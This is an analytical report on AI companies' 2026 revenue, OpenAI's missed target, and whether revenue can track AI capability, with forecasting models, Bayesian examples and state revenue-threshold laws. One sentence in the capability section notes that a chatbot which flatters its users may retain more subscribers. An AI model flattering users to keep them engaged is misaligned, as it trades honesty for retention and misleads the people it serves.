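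OpenAI and Anthropic had expected their combined revenue to grow more slowly than it did. Epoch AI, drawing on press reports, wrote that OpenAI was budgeting for growth of about 2.2 times in 2026 and that Anthropic projected four times or less. If these forecasts refer to run rates, the two companies expected to end the year at no more than about $82 billion combined, a total they passed by August. Extrapolating from past trends, Epoch AI also estimated that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in August 2026, at about $43 billion. But Anthropic's run rate had already passed $47 billion in May, Fortune (2026) reported, and its revenue exceeded OpenAI's for the first time in the second quarter.

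### The missed target

The Wall Street Journal reported on 4 December that OpenAI had ended November with a run rate of about $50 billion, the same as in September and about 20% below its internal expectations. OpenAI must therefore have expected about $62.5 billion. In October it had told investors to expect at least $70 billion by the end of the year. OpenAI was probably expecting to grow at a constant percentage rate, because growing that way from $50 billion at the end of September to $70 billion at the end of December would have put it at $62.6 billion at the end of November.

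That path required OpenAI's run rate to grow by 12% a month. It had grown by about 19% a month in the third quarter, so the company missed a forecast that already allowed for a slowdown. To reach $70 billion on time, the run rate would have to grow by 40% in December.

OpenAI had also raised its target during a very good summer. Its $50 billion run rate fell short of the new target, but was about 2.4 times the run rate of about $21 billion at the start of 2026, slightly more than the growth OpenAI had reportedly budgeted for.

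The November figures come from people the Journal did not name. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, attributes the 20% to one of them. Landymore and Forlini both relay the Journal's report, so their articles don't independently confirm it, but OpenAI doesn't dispute the numbers in the replies they quote.

The evidence for the third quarter is better. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) cites reports from three news organizations, one of which had seen documents, that OpenAI's quarterly revenue rose from $6.7 billion to $10 billion. A run rate that climbed steadily from $30 billion to $50 billion over the quarter would produce about $9.8 billion in revenue, so the September starting point looks sound.

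OpenAI's next quarterly result could look healthy even if the Journal is right. An annualized run rate of $50 billion throughout the fourth quarter would produce $12.5 billion in revenue, 25% more than in the third. If the run rate had been on a path to $70 billion, revenue for the quarter would have been about $14.9 billion.

The timing of the measurement may explain a small part of the miss. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that holidays can move its run rate, and the same should apply to OpenAI. The last four weeks of November include Thanksgiving and the Friday after it, when many Americans are off work. Losing two of 20 working days could lower metered revenue from American businesses by up to 10%. Because these businesses supply only part of OpenAI's sales, the total would fall by a few percent at most.

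### The reception of GPT-6.2

The Journal's sources blamed GPT-6.2 for at least part of the stall, but the timing suggests it wasn't the main cause. OpenAI released the model in mid-November, so it was on sale for only about two of the nine weeks in which revenue failed to grow. The launch could still explain much of the missed target if OpenAI had expected the model to bring in most of the quarter's growth. But it couldn't explain why revenue was flat in October, unless customers had put off spending while they waited for it.

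GPT-6.2 Astra, the flagship version, did very well in independent tests. On 17 November Artificial Analysis ranked it second among all models, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and Epoch AI found the two roughly tied on its own index. One early tester was very impressed by how well GPT-6.2 operates a computer, but "genuinely hated" some aspects of it and recommended Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, although Opus ranked lower.

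Buyers may prefer a lower-ranked model because most benchmarks score only the finished answer. Suppose one model completes 90 of 100 coding tasks correctly, and its work takes ten minutes per task to check. Another completes 88, but its work is clearer and takes five minutes per task to check. If each failure takes up another half hour of a programmer's time, the first model requires 1,300 minutes and the second 860, so a sensible buyer would choose the second. Price, speed and familiarity can also outweigh a small difference in score.

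But a few testers' opinions are weak evidence about sales. Early testers are mostly programmers, while much of OpenAI's revenue comes from ChatGPT subscribers, who may hardly notice which version they use.

### Price cuts and cheaper models

Price cuts seem to have helped OpenAI in the summer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg story, attributes the company's regained momentum partly to "aggressive price cuts", new models and AI agents. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* credits newer models and business products.

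The same price cuts could have held revenue down in the autumn, once rivals responded. By then Anthropic's cheapest current model cost the same as OpenAI's. Average token prices on Ramp's platform fell 21% in the latest month covered by its October data. If OpenAI's average price fell that much in both October and November, its customers would have had to buy 60% more tokens to keep its metered revenue from falling.

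GPT-6.2 itself may have added to the pressure. Artificial Analysis found that the cheaper version, Sol, matched the overall score of September's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, at about 15% of the cost per task. A customer satisfied with Astra could switch to Sol and cut their bill by about 85%. They would then have to run nearly seven times as many tasks for OpenAI to earn the same revenue from them.

If falling prices explain the stall, OpenAI's users were getting much more AI for the same money, which would be decoupling on a small scale. OpenAI doesn't publish how many tokens it sells, so outsiders can't check whether this happened.

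There is little evidence that open-weight models took OpenAI's customers. Amazon's Ergo came out on 1 December, too late to affect November's sales. Chinese open-weight models had been gaining users since the spring, but OpenAI's run rate still rose by about 70% in the third quarter. These models could still have limited what OpenAI can charge for simple work.

Price pressure also affected Anthropic, but Nolan reports that its revenue still rose 47% in the third quarter from the previous quarter. It would have risen 52% without price cuts and discounts, which reduced third-quarter sales by roughly $600 million. Falling prices could therefore have slowed OpenAI's growth, but they don't explain why it stopped while Anthropic's continued.

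### Gains at Anthropic and Google

In mid-October, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (Wheatley, 2026) reported Anthropic's early figures for the third quarter. Anthropic's amended prospectus of 2 November put revenue slightly higher, at $16.96 billion, and growth at 47%, compared with 144% in the second quarter.

A later amendment to Anthropic's filing showed that its revenue kept growing after September. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, reports a run rate of about $81 billion on 31 October and calculates that it was about $71 billion a month earlier, an increase of 14%. Anthropic calculates its run rate by adding 13 times its metered sales over the latest 28 days to 12 times its monthly subscription fees. No outside party has verified the figure, and Anthropic warns in the filing that growth will slow, possibly sharply.

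The two companies appear to have grown quickly at different times. Anthropic's run rate rose from a reported $65 billion at the end of July to about $71 billion at the end of September, or 4.5% a month. Over roughly the same period, OpenAI's rose from just over $40 billion in mid-August to $50 billion. In October Anthropic added $10 billion to its run rate, while OpenAI apparently added little or nothing.

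The sizes of these changes are similar too. At the end of October, Anthropic's run rate was about $7 billion above the roughly $74 billion it would have reached at its earlier pace. If OpenAI's run rate was still $50 billion, it was about $6 billion below the roughly $56 billion it needed to be on track for its target. This is what one would expect if customers had given Anthropic work that OpenAI was counting on. But nobody has published OpenAI's October run rate, the other figures are rough, and August holidays may have slowed Anthropic's growth before the autumn.

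A few hundred large customers could quickly shift billions of dollars between developers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) adds that about 250 of Anthropic's customers had each spent at least $10 million over the previous year.

Landymore reports a somewhat different explanation from people inside OpenAI, who said that customers had not increased their spending. OpenAI may have kept its existing customers while Anthropic won most of the new work. In that case, OpenAI kept its existing sales but missed out on the growth it expected.

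Google's part is harder to assess because it doesn't report its model sales separately. Its Neon model was taking market share on OpenRouter, according to Forlini, but it came out in late November and had little time to affect that month's sales. Gemini 4 Carbon, released in late October, is a more plausible cause. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, reports that Carbon beat Opus 5.5 on several benchmarks, though benchmark results can be a poor guide to sales, as they were for GPT-6.2.

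### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI told Fortune that its advertising was "scaling rapidly", that its run rate from business customers had doubled in the third quarter, and that it was also focusing on its Daybreak cybersecurity products. It described itself as an increasingly diversified business in the very early stages of realizing AI's economic potential.

The claim about business customers is the most important, but it covers the months before revenue stalled. OpenAI's president said in early November that most of the company's revenue now came from businesses (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). If that was already true at the end of September, the run rate from businesses was at least $25 billion. Half of that had been added since June, so businesses would have supplied at least $12.5 billion of the $20 billion increase over the quarter. For the total to stay flat afterward,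 growth in business sales must have slowed abruptly, or consumer revenue must have fallen.

Advertising is too small to close the gap soon. It was bringing in $1 billion a year in August. Even if that had tripled by the end of November, the extra $2 billion would cover less than a sixth of the $12.5 billion shortfall. OpenAI gave no sales figure for Daybreak.

OpenAI can survive a weak quarter. Forlini reports that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet and expects to use $45 billion of cash in 2026, more than it had planned. But a long stall would make it harder to pay for new computing power, and OpenAI is already struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round.

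### One company's miss and an industry's

OpenAI's revenue could fall short for years without any decoupling if other frontier developers earned the difference. An industry shortfall means that frontier developers together earn less than people expected from the progress of their models.

The two companies' combined quarterly revenue kept growing up to September, but more slowly. The table's first-quarter figure for OpenAI is calculated from its second-quarter revenue and reported growth of 18%.

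| Quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Combined | Combined growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $5.7 billion | $4.7 billion | $10.4 billion | |
| April–June | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $18.3 billion | 75% |
| July–September | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion | $27.0 billion | 48% |

The third-quarter increase of $8.7 billion was larger in dollars than the second quarter's $7.9 billion. Only run rates are available after September. The combined run rate was about $121 billion at the end of September and, if OpenAI's stayed level, about $131 billion at the end of October. At that pace, it would double in about nine months. It had nearly doubled in the first quarter of the year, then doubled again in about four months.

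Demand for AI was therefore still growing in October, though more slowly than before. You and Bye had said in August that growth might slow. They compared the boom in coding agents to the launch of ChatGPT, after which OpenAI's growth slowed from more than tenfold in 2023 to threefold in 2024. Slower growth across the market would have made OpenAI's target harder to reach even if the company had lost no work to Anthropic.

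The flat spending on Ramp's platform is weak evidence of an industry-wide stall. Ramp's customers spent 0.5% more on Anthropic's tokens in October, while Anthropic's overall run rate rose 14%.

Share price movements on 4 December were consistent with the view that OpenAI's problems were mostly specific to the company. Anthropic's shares were roughly flat that day, while those of CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI companies, fell 12%. Investors may have expected OpenAI to spend less on computing without expecting Anthropic to sell less. Nvidia's shares fell 8%, but its chief executive had appeared before a Senate committee the day before, so the drop may have had little to do with OpenAI.

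The combined total for OpenAI and Anthropic leaves out much of the industry's revenue. You and Bye cite an estimate by the research newsletter Exponential View that the whole generative AI industry had a revenue run rate of about $175 billion in June, after removing double counting. The two companies made up only about half of that, and much of the rest went to Google, Microsoft and application companies. Google Cloud's sales grew 103% in the third quarter, but they include computing power as well as models, and some came from Anthropic.

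Accounting differences can also raise AI developers' combined revenue even when customers spend the same amount. If a customer moves $100 of spending from OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud to Claude on Amazon's, Anthropic records $100 more in revenue. OpenAI's recorded revenue doesn't fall, because it had already stopped receiving revenue from those Microsoft sales.

The evidence suggests that OpenAI missed its target because it lost expected business to Anthropic during a broader slowdown, and price cuts probably contributed. It doesn't show how much each cause mattered, mainly because Anthropic's November sales are unknown. Anthropic is a listed company, so it will have to publish figures from which investors can work out its fourth-quarter revenue. That revenue should be about $20 billion if Anthropic's run rate stayed at $81 billion after October, or nearly $22 billion if it kept growing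 at October's pace. The lower result would mean that both leading developers had stalled, and would make an industry-wide shortfall much more likely.

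## What revenue can show about capability

When developers' sales stall, their models may have stopped becoming more useful, or useful models may have become cheap. Revenue alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Many forecasters still follow revenue closely because benchmark scores also have serious weaknesses.

### The case for revenue as an indicator

Customers pay for AI when it does something they want done, so revenue depends on everything people use the models for, weighted by what they will pay. A benchmark covers only the tasks that its designers thought of and knew how to grade. Developers can also raise a benchmark score by training on similar questions, but revenue is harder to raise this way because customers can cancel if their work doesn't improve.

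Revenue also has natural units. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* argues that most benchmark scores don't, especially when a test mixes very different tasks. A rise from 60% to 70% could be a small improvement or a huge one, depending on which questions the designers included. Dollars are comparable across tasks and years, apart from accounting differences and inflation, and can be measured against the size of the world economy.

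Developers can raise revenue without making a model more capable. A chatbot that flatters its users may keep more subscribers than a blunt one, and advertising income depends on how long people spend using the product. Sales to businesses that check the model's work are better evidence of capability than sales to consumers.

The strongest case for treating revenue as evidence of capability comes from You and Bye, who point out that the world pays OpenAI and Anthropic almost $10 billion a month, so today's models must be useful to someone. Revenue can grow through progress, as better models do more, or through diffusion, as more people take up existing models. Diffusion normally slows after a few years. If revenue keeps multiplying for much longer, each new level of capability is probably opening a new market before the last one fills up.

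If the two companies' combined revenue kept tripling every year, it would reach the size of today's world economy in about six years. The calculation is not a forecast, and You and Bye call it very naive. They use it to argue that either growth will slow within six years or AI will have dramatically reshaped the economy. But both could happen, because a collapse in prices could slow revenue growth even as AI reshapes the economy. So continued tripling would be nearly conclusive evidence of transformation, but a slowdown would not rule it out.

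You and Bye also suggest that revenue can set a floor on the industry's eventual size. If benchmark scores and revenue both grow quickly and combined revenue passes $300 billion a year by August 2027, they expect AI to become a trillion-dollar industry eventually, even if capability stops improving at that point. Customers would keep finding uses for the models, but a freeze in capability could be the worst case for frontier developers, because open-weight models would catch up within months and push prices toward the cost of running them. Use could then grow tenfold without anyone making a trillion dollars in sales.

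### From revenue to automated coding

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, uses revenue to help estimate when AI will automate programming. It defines an Automated Coder as an AI so good at coding that the leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In the summer of 2026, the group added revenue to its forecasting model as one of three ways to estimate how capable an Automated Coder must be.

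The method starts from a measure of capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The leading developer's annualized revenue has so far risen tenfold for every 15 points on the index. If E₀ and R₀ are today's index level and revenue, the revenue expected at some higher level E is:

R = R₀ × 10^((E − E₀)/15)

The forecasters then guess R*, the revenue that the leading developer would have when it first reached an Automated Coder. Turning the formula around gives the index level at which that should happen:

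E* = E₀ + 15 × log₁₀(R*/R₀)

The rest of the model projects when the index will reach a given level, based on growth in computing power, the work of human researchers and the speed-up from AI that helps with research. The index was at 161 when the group published its update, and the group estimated that it was rising by 15 points a year. Because the model forecasts revenue from capability rather than from the date, it can account for a slowdown in data center construction, or for faster progress as AI takes over research.

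Suppose R* is $1 trillion, an illustrative figure, and R₀ is the $65 billion run rate Anthropic reportedly had in July. Revenue must then rise about 15-fold. That takes 17.8 points, which puts E* at about 179. At 15 points a year, the Automated Coder would arrive in a little over 14 months.

The group thinks the historical relationship is too steep to last. Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expect growth to slow soon, and their median for current growth is five to seven times a year. At that rate, revenue would reach the same $1 trillion in 17 to 20 months. Tripling the threshold to $3 trillion adds only seven or eight months. If revenue grew 2.5-fold a year, closer to the recent pace of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, even $1 trillion would be three years away. The growth rate therefore affects the timing more than the threshold does, although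 the threshold is more obviously a guess.

Revenue growth since the summer has been much slower than the formula implies. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 169 on the index according to Epoch AI's newsletter, 8 points above the group's starting level. An 8-point gain should multiply revenue by 3.4 at the historical rate, or by at least 2.4 at the group's slower rate. Anthropic's run rate rose by only about 25% between the end of July and the end of October. Three months isn't long enough to reject the relationship, since customers take time to adopt a new model and Astra is a competitor's model. If the gap is still there in mid-2027, revenue will probably have stopped following the index as it did before.

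### What the forecasters object to in their own method

The AI Futures Project lists several weaknesses of using revenue. A developer can increase its sales with the same models by moving chips from research to paying customers or by raising its margin on inference, and the formula ignores both. Even if chip allocation and margins stayed constant, revenue might not grow exponentially with the index. The group tries to account for these problems by adjusting its estimates intuitively, so the numbers that go into the equations are less exact than the equations themselves.

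It is also unclear how much revenue an Automated Coder would bring in, because the leading developer might keep it for internal research or competitors might quickly match it.

For these reasons the forecasters give more weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. One of them estimates a current uplift of 2, expects an Automated Coder to correspond to about 20, and thinks the uplift minus one doubles every five months. It would therefore take about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, for the uplift minus one to grow from 1 to 19. This estimate also depends on guesses, but the threshold is easier to reason about because it concerns engineering work directly.

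The group's three methods, based on revenue, uplift and the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. The group takes this as a somewhat encouraging sign. It is weaker evidence than agreement between fully separate forecasts, because the group uses each method mainly to set how capable an Automated Coder must be, then uses the same model of computing power and research to turn that into a date. The group also acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously chosen estimates that fit their existing views.

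Decoupling would make the revenue method's forecasts too late. Suppose an Automated Coder arrives when developers' revenue is a tenth of what the forecasters expected. Growing five- to sevenfold a year, revenue would take another 14 to 17 months to reach their threshold, so their forecast would be late by that much. If decoupling also slowed revenue growth, the error would keep growing.

### Patel's argument from missing trillions

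The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used low revenue as evidence of low capability. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel argued that if AI models were really like human workers on a server, companies would already be spending trillions of dollars a year on them. Office workers and other knowledge workers earn tens of trillions in wages, and Patel put AI companies' revenue four orders of magnitude below that. (Three is closer, given OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate of about $30 billion at the start of 2026.)

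Patel rejected the usual explanation that new technology spreads slowly. Skilled immigrants fit into unfamiliar companies quickly, and a humanlike AI should fit in even faster, because it could read all of a company's messages and documents within minutes. Employers can't be sure how well a new hire will perform, but they could copy an AI worker that had already done the job well. Patel concluded that the models lacked important abilities, above all learning on the job as people do.

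The argument about adoption is persuasive, but whether adoption brings trillions in revenue depends on price. Suppose an AI system can use $3,000 of computing a year to do a job that pays $60,000. If it replaces 100 million workers and a single seller charges nearly the full wage, the seller earns almost $6 trillion a year. If several developers offer equally good systems and chips are plentiful, competition pushes the price toward $3,000 and revenue toward $300 billion. The labor market would change just as much in both cases. Low revenue was good evidence of missing abilities in 2025 mainly because companies had not replaced many workers with AI at any price.

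In December 2025, Patel expected AI developers to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without having automated all knowledge work. By October 2026, the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic was already around $130 billion. Patel's forecast of capability changed even more. Earlier in 2026, Patel thought AI was at least the better part of a decade away from matching the best human experts in every field. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), published that November, Patel expected this to happen by 2030.

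Patel's first reasons are progress in mathematics and signs that AI is speeding up AI research. Sales figures don't include the work AI does inside the companies that develop it. METR, an independent evaluation organization, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-scoped tasks as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. At OpenAI, the researchers who used AI most increased their use of internal coding agents from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000 a day over the summer. Anthropic estimated that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

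*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) repeats the observation behind Patel's 2025 argument, that current models are worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't replace Patel's video editor. Patel now expects AI to become very good at AI research first, and the resulting progress to lead to broader abilities.

Revenue would be a late warning if AI became transformative by automating AI research. The market for AI researchers is tiny compared with the market for all knowledge work, and a developer would want to keep its best automated researchers for itself. Revenue is better evidence of how many kinds of work AI can do than of how good it is at the few that matter most for further AI progress.

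### How far a missed target should change a forecast

Suppose an observer thinks AI is equally likely to have high or low capability in 2028, where high means that it can do most of a typical office worker's job. Developers have set an ambitious combined revenue target for that year. The probabilities in this example are invented. If capability is high, developers have a 0.4 chance of missing the target, because they might still set their prices too low or run short of chips. If capability is low, the chance is 0.9.

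In 100 such situations, 50 with high capability and 50 with low, developers would miss the target in 20 of the high-capability cases and 45 of the low-capability ones. Since 20 of the 65 misses are high-capability cases, an observer who sees a miss should lower the probability of high capability from 50% to 31%. Developers would hit the target in the remaining 30 high-capability cases and 5 low-capability ones, so after a hit the observer should raise that probability from 50% to 86%.

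Decoupling makes developers more likely to miss the revenue target when capability is high. If half of the high-capability cases involve decoupling, and developers always miss the target in those, the chance of a miss given high capability rises from 40% to 70%. Developers then miss in 35 of the 50 high-capability cases and 45 of the 50 low-capability ones. The probability of high capability is therefore 44% after a miss and 75% after a hit.

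| Assumption | Chance of a miss if capability is high | Chance of a miss if capability is low | High capability after a miss | High capability after a hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious target, no decoupling | 0.4 | 0.9 | 31% | 86% |
| Ambitious target, decoupling in half of high-capability cases | 0.7 | 0.9 | 44% | 75% |
| Easy target, no decoupling | 0.1 | 0.5 | 17% | 64% |

An observer who takes decoupling seriously should therefore still lower their estimate of capability after a missed revenue target, but by less than someone who ignores decoupling. The miss raises the probability of low capability from 50% to 56%, and that of high capability with decoupling from 25% to 31%. Someone who treats every miss as proof of decoupling ignores low capability, which is the more likely of the two. A miss would be equally likely under high and low capability only if decoupling occurred in five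 sixths of the high-capability cases, and revenue would then provide no evidence about capability either way.

Hitting the ambitious revenue target is stronger evidence of high capability than missing it is of low capability, because developers can miss for many reasons but can rarely earn that much without very useful models. Decoupling weakens both kinds of evidence. Without it, a hit multiplies the odds of high versus low capability by six, while a miss divides them by 2.25.

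The third row of the table is an exception. When a target is so easy that developers would often reach it with mediocre models, a miss is much stronger evidence about capability than a hit. The significance of a miss therefore depends on how demanding the target was, and OpenAI's target for late 2026 was demanding.

Several missed revenue targets in a row are weaker evidence than they look. If a price war causes OpenAI to miss its targets in November, December and January, the three misses are largely one piece of evidence, and an observer who treats them as independent will become far too pessimistic.

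### When high revenue misleads

Investors sometimes pay for part of what customers use. Reuters' *AI startups revolutionize coding industry, leading to sky-high valuations* (June 2025) cited four investors who said Windsurf, like Cursor, had a negative gross margin. If programmers pay such a company $100 and it spends $120 on tokens, the model developer's sales include $20 from the start-up's investors. The programmers might not have paid $120 for the same service. Model developers can also subsidize customers by selling subscriptions for less than it costs to serve heavy users.

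Circular deals also inflate revenue. Suppose a developer invests $10 million in a start-up, which spends $8 million of it on the developer's models. The developer books $8 million in sales even if the start-up never finds a customer. In the late 1990s, equipment makers such as Lucent lent money to new telephone companies, which used it to buy the lenders' equipment. Sales fell sharply when those customers ran out of money. A circular deal can still involve useful work, and the revenue is better evidence of that if money from outside customers eventually replaces the investment.

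Speculative spending is harder to identify, because the customer uses its own money. A company may buy AI for its whole staff because competitors have done so, or because it hopes to learn what the tools are good for. Its payments reflect hopes for future AI more than the usefulness of current AI. Renewals help distinguish this spending from spending on tools that are already useful, since a company that still pays full price in its third year has probably found a use. Flat spending on AI could be a good sign if companies were replacing failed experiments with tools that worked.

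These distortions matter less the larger revenue is and the longer it lasts. Investors could subsidize $20 billion of sales for a few years, but nobody could subsidize $5 trillion a year for long. Revenue on that scale would have to come mostly from customers who found AI worth paying for, though developers with strong market power could still charge a large part of what it was worth.

### Measures of use and spending

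The quantity of AI work would be a better indicator than revenue if anyone could adjust it for quality. Suppose customers buy 100 million tasks at $1 each in one year and 400 million equally difficult tasks at 20 cents each the next. Revenue falls from $100 million to $80 million even though AI does four times as much work. If the second year's tasks are also twice as valuable on average, the adjusted quantity rises eightfold.

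Government statisticians have long faced this problem with computers. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis has adjusted computer prices for quality since 1985, because the price of computing has fallen much faster than the price of a machine. A simple version for AI would divide the growth in spending by the change in the cost of a fixed level of ability. This could exaggerate the gains. If that cost falls 13-fold while spending stays flat, adjusted use appears to rise 13-fold, although many customers may only be using more capable models for work that older ones did just as well. Weighting each finished task by the hours a person would have needed avoids some of this exaggeration, but developers don't publish such counts.

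Some of the computing power used for inference produces no sales for frontier developers, such as the power that runs free chatbots, open-weight models on private machines and a developer's own agents. Anyone who tracks only the leading companies will miss much of the world's inference computing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, most of it outside the frontier developers. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that OpenAI and Anthropic were getting about a third of the new computing power coming online in 2026.

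Outsiders can estimate how many chips exist more easily than how they are used. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, but much of that spending goes to research. Developers have also been moving computing power from inference to training, so inference could shrink at the leading companies while their models improved. Efficiency gains can also reduce the computing power used for inference even as customers use AI more. If new software lets each chip do four times as much work and customers double their use, that computing power halves.

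Revenue across the whole supply chain would show whether customers were paying for AI even when frontier developers didn't receive the money. But adding up every company's sales counts the same dollar several times. Suppose a customer pays $100 for an application, its maker pays a developer $60, the developer pays a cloud company $30, and the cloud company pays a chipmaker $15. Total sales are $205, but the customer spent only $100. After these payments, the application maker keeps $40, the developer keeps $30, and the cloud company and chipmaker keep $15 each, which adds up to the $100 the customer spent.

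This measure should count customers' payments but not investment, so Nvidia's sales count only to the extent that AI users eventually pay for the chips. Revenue estimates also disagree more for some companies than others. Epoch AI found that its estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic were within 15% of other public estimates, but those for Google DeepMind differed by 48% to 85%, possibly because the estimates covered different things. Even perfect figures would omit the value users get beyond what they pay, so supply-chain revenue could stay flat while falling prices made AI far more useful.

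### Direct tests of capability

Benchmarks measure what models can do whether or not anyone buys them. The ECI makes scores from different benchmarks comparable, by a method that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes. Each model m has a capability C, each benchmark b has a difficulty D, and a slope α sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

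A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The method finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the published scores at once. It can compare two models that were never given the same test if other models connect their results.

Epoch AI finds that the highest score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. The scores have a margin of error. For OpenAI's o1-mini, the 90% range runs from 133 to 138, which is more than four months of progress at that pace. Some of the underlying results come from outside organizations that tested different models under different conditions. The index's developers describe it as an early attempt at combining benchmarks.

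Developers can overfit their models to benchmarks, but Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that this is a bigger problem for comparing models at one moment than for tracking progress over several years. Developers overfitted to older benchmarks too, and solving those still coincided with real improvements. Benchmarks also saturate, and one on which every model scores nearly 100% can't be used to rank them. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* discusses harder replacements, including long coding projects and unsolved mathematical problems.

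High benchmark scores don't show that a model can do a job. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although Fable and Astra were at the top of the index. The test covers only one organization's work, but it shows why revenue can be modest even when scores are very high.

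Uplift studies come closer to the workplace because they measure how much faster people finish a job with AI, but their results vary a lot. According to the AI Futures Project, METR found that AI made programmers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast, far below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff estimated. METR considered its figures too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Uplift studies could still detect progress inside a developer long before it affected sales, if the developer let outsiders run them.

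### Measured productivity

Transformative AI must eventually raise what an economy can produce, so productivity measures its effect more directly than developers' revenue does. Productivity also includes gains that nobody pays a developer for, such as those from open-weight models or free scientific results, once businesses use them.

But productivity statistics respond slowly and are noisy, so they give poor early warning of AI's effects, though they are a good way to confirm large ones eventually. Suppose output per hour normally grows by 1.5% a year, and that growth varies by about a percentage point for reasons unrelated to AI. If AI adds 0.3 points, economists may need many years to detect it. If it adds 5 points, they will notice almost immediately, though they may still argue about the cause.

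Investment in a major new technology can lower measured productivity at first. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that companies adopting such a technology spend many hours on training, new procedures and other assets that statisticians mostly don't count as output. Those hours appear in the statistics immediately, but the benefits arrive later. Official productivity statistics also leave out most of what people gain from free chatbots at home and most improvements in government services.

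### Matching the measures to the mechanisms

| Reason revenue is low | Most useful measure | Pattern that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Falling prices | Quality-adjusted use | Use grows quickly while spending stays flat |
| Open-weight competition | Inference computing power | Use grows on machines outside frontier developers |
| Compute owners selling models | Supply-chain revenue | Customers spend more, but cloud companies keep the payments |
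| Applications and platforms | Supply-chain revenue | Application makers' margins rise as they spend less on models |
| Gains kept by users | Quality-adjusted use and productivity | Businesses produce more without paying more for AI |
| Government control | Inference computing power | Government data centers are busy but generate no sales |
| Withheld models and internal use | Direct tests and uplift studies | Unreleased models do far better than those on sale |
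| Slow adoption | Direct tests and quality-adjusted use | Scores rise while use outside software stays low |

Several of these measures depend on private data, and a government could hide what its chips are doing. Even imperfect figures can help distinguish low capability from decoupling, which revenue can't do. In the invented example with decoupling, a missed target left a 44% chance of high capability. Suppose that after a miss, rapid growth in quality-adjusted use has a probability of 0.8 if capability is high and 0.2 if it is low. Observing rapid growth would then raise the 44% to 76%, and observing slow growth would cut it to 16%.

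## Laws and contracts that use developer income as a test

Some laws and contracts already depend on how much an AI developer earns. California and New York apply their strictest AI safety duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft reportedly once defined artificial general intelligence by profits, and a proposal called the windfall clause would have AI companies give away part of any enormous profits. If AI becomes transformative while its developers earn little, rules like these could fail to cover the companies they were meant for.

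### Revenue thresholds in California and New York

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025, and its duties are already in effect, according to National Law Review. The law covers any "frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places heavier duties on a "large frontier developer". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, defines this as a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had "annual gross revenues in excess of five hundred million dollars" in the previous calendar year.

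Large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. They must also summarize their risk assessments whenever they release a new model, and regularly send the state a summary of any risks from using their models internally. Other frontier developers only have to publish basic facts about each model they release, such as its intended uses, and report serious safety incidents within 15 days.

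New York's RAISE Act originally defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, according to JD Supra. The state then replaced this test with California's revenue threshold (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The governor signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). The revenue test in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same wording as California's. In both states, the fines for breaking these rules apply only to large developers.

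These laws would still cover today's leading developers if decoupling occurred. OpenAI's revenue run rate of about $50 billion is 100 times the threshold, so its revenue could fall by 90% and still be ten times the threshold. Companies with large businesses outside AI would also remain covered, because the test counts all of a group's revenue. Amazon, for example, far exceeds the threshold even if it earns nothing from its open-weight model Ergo.

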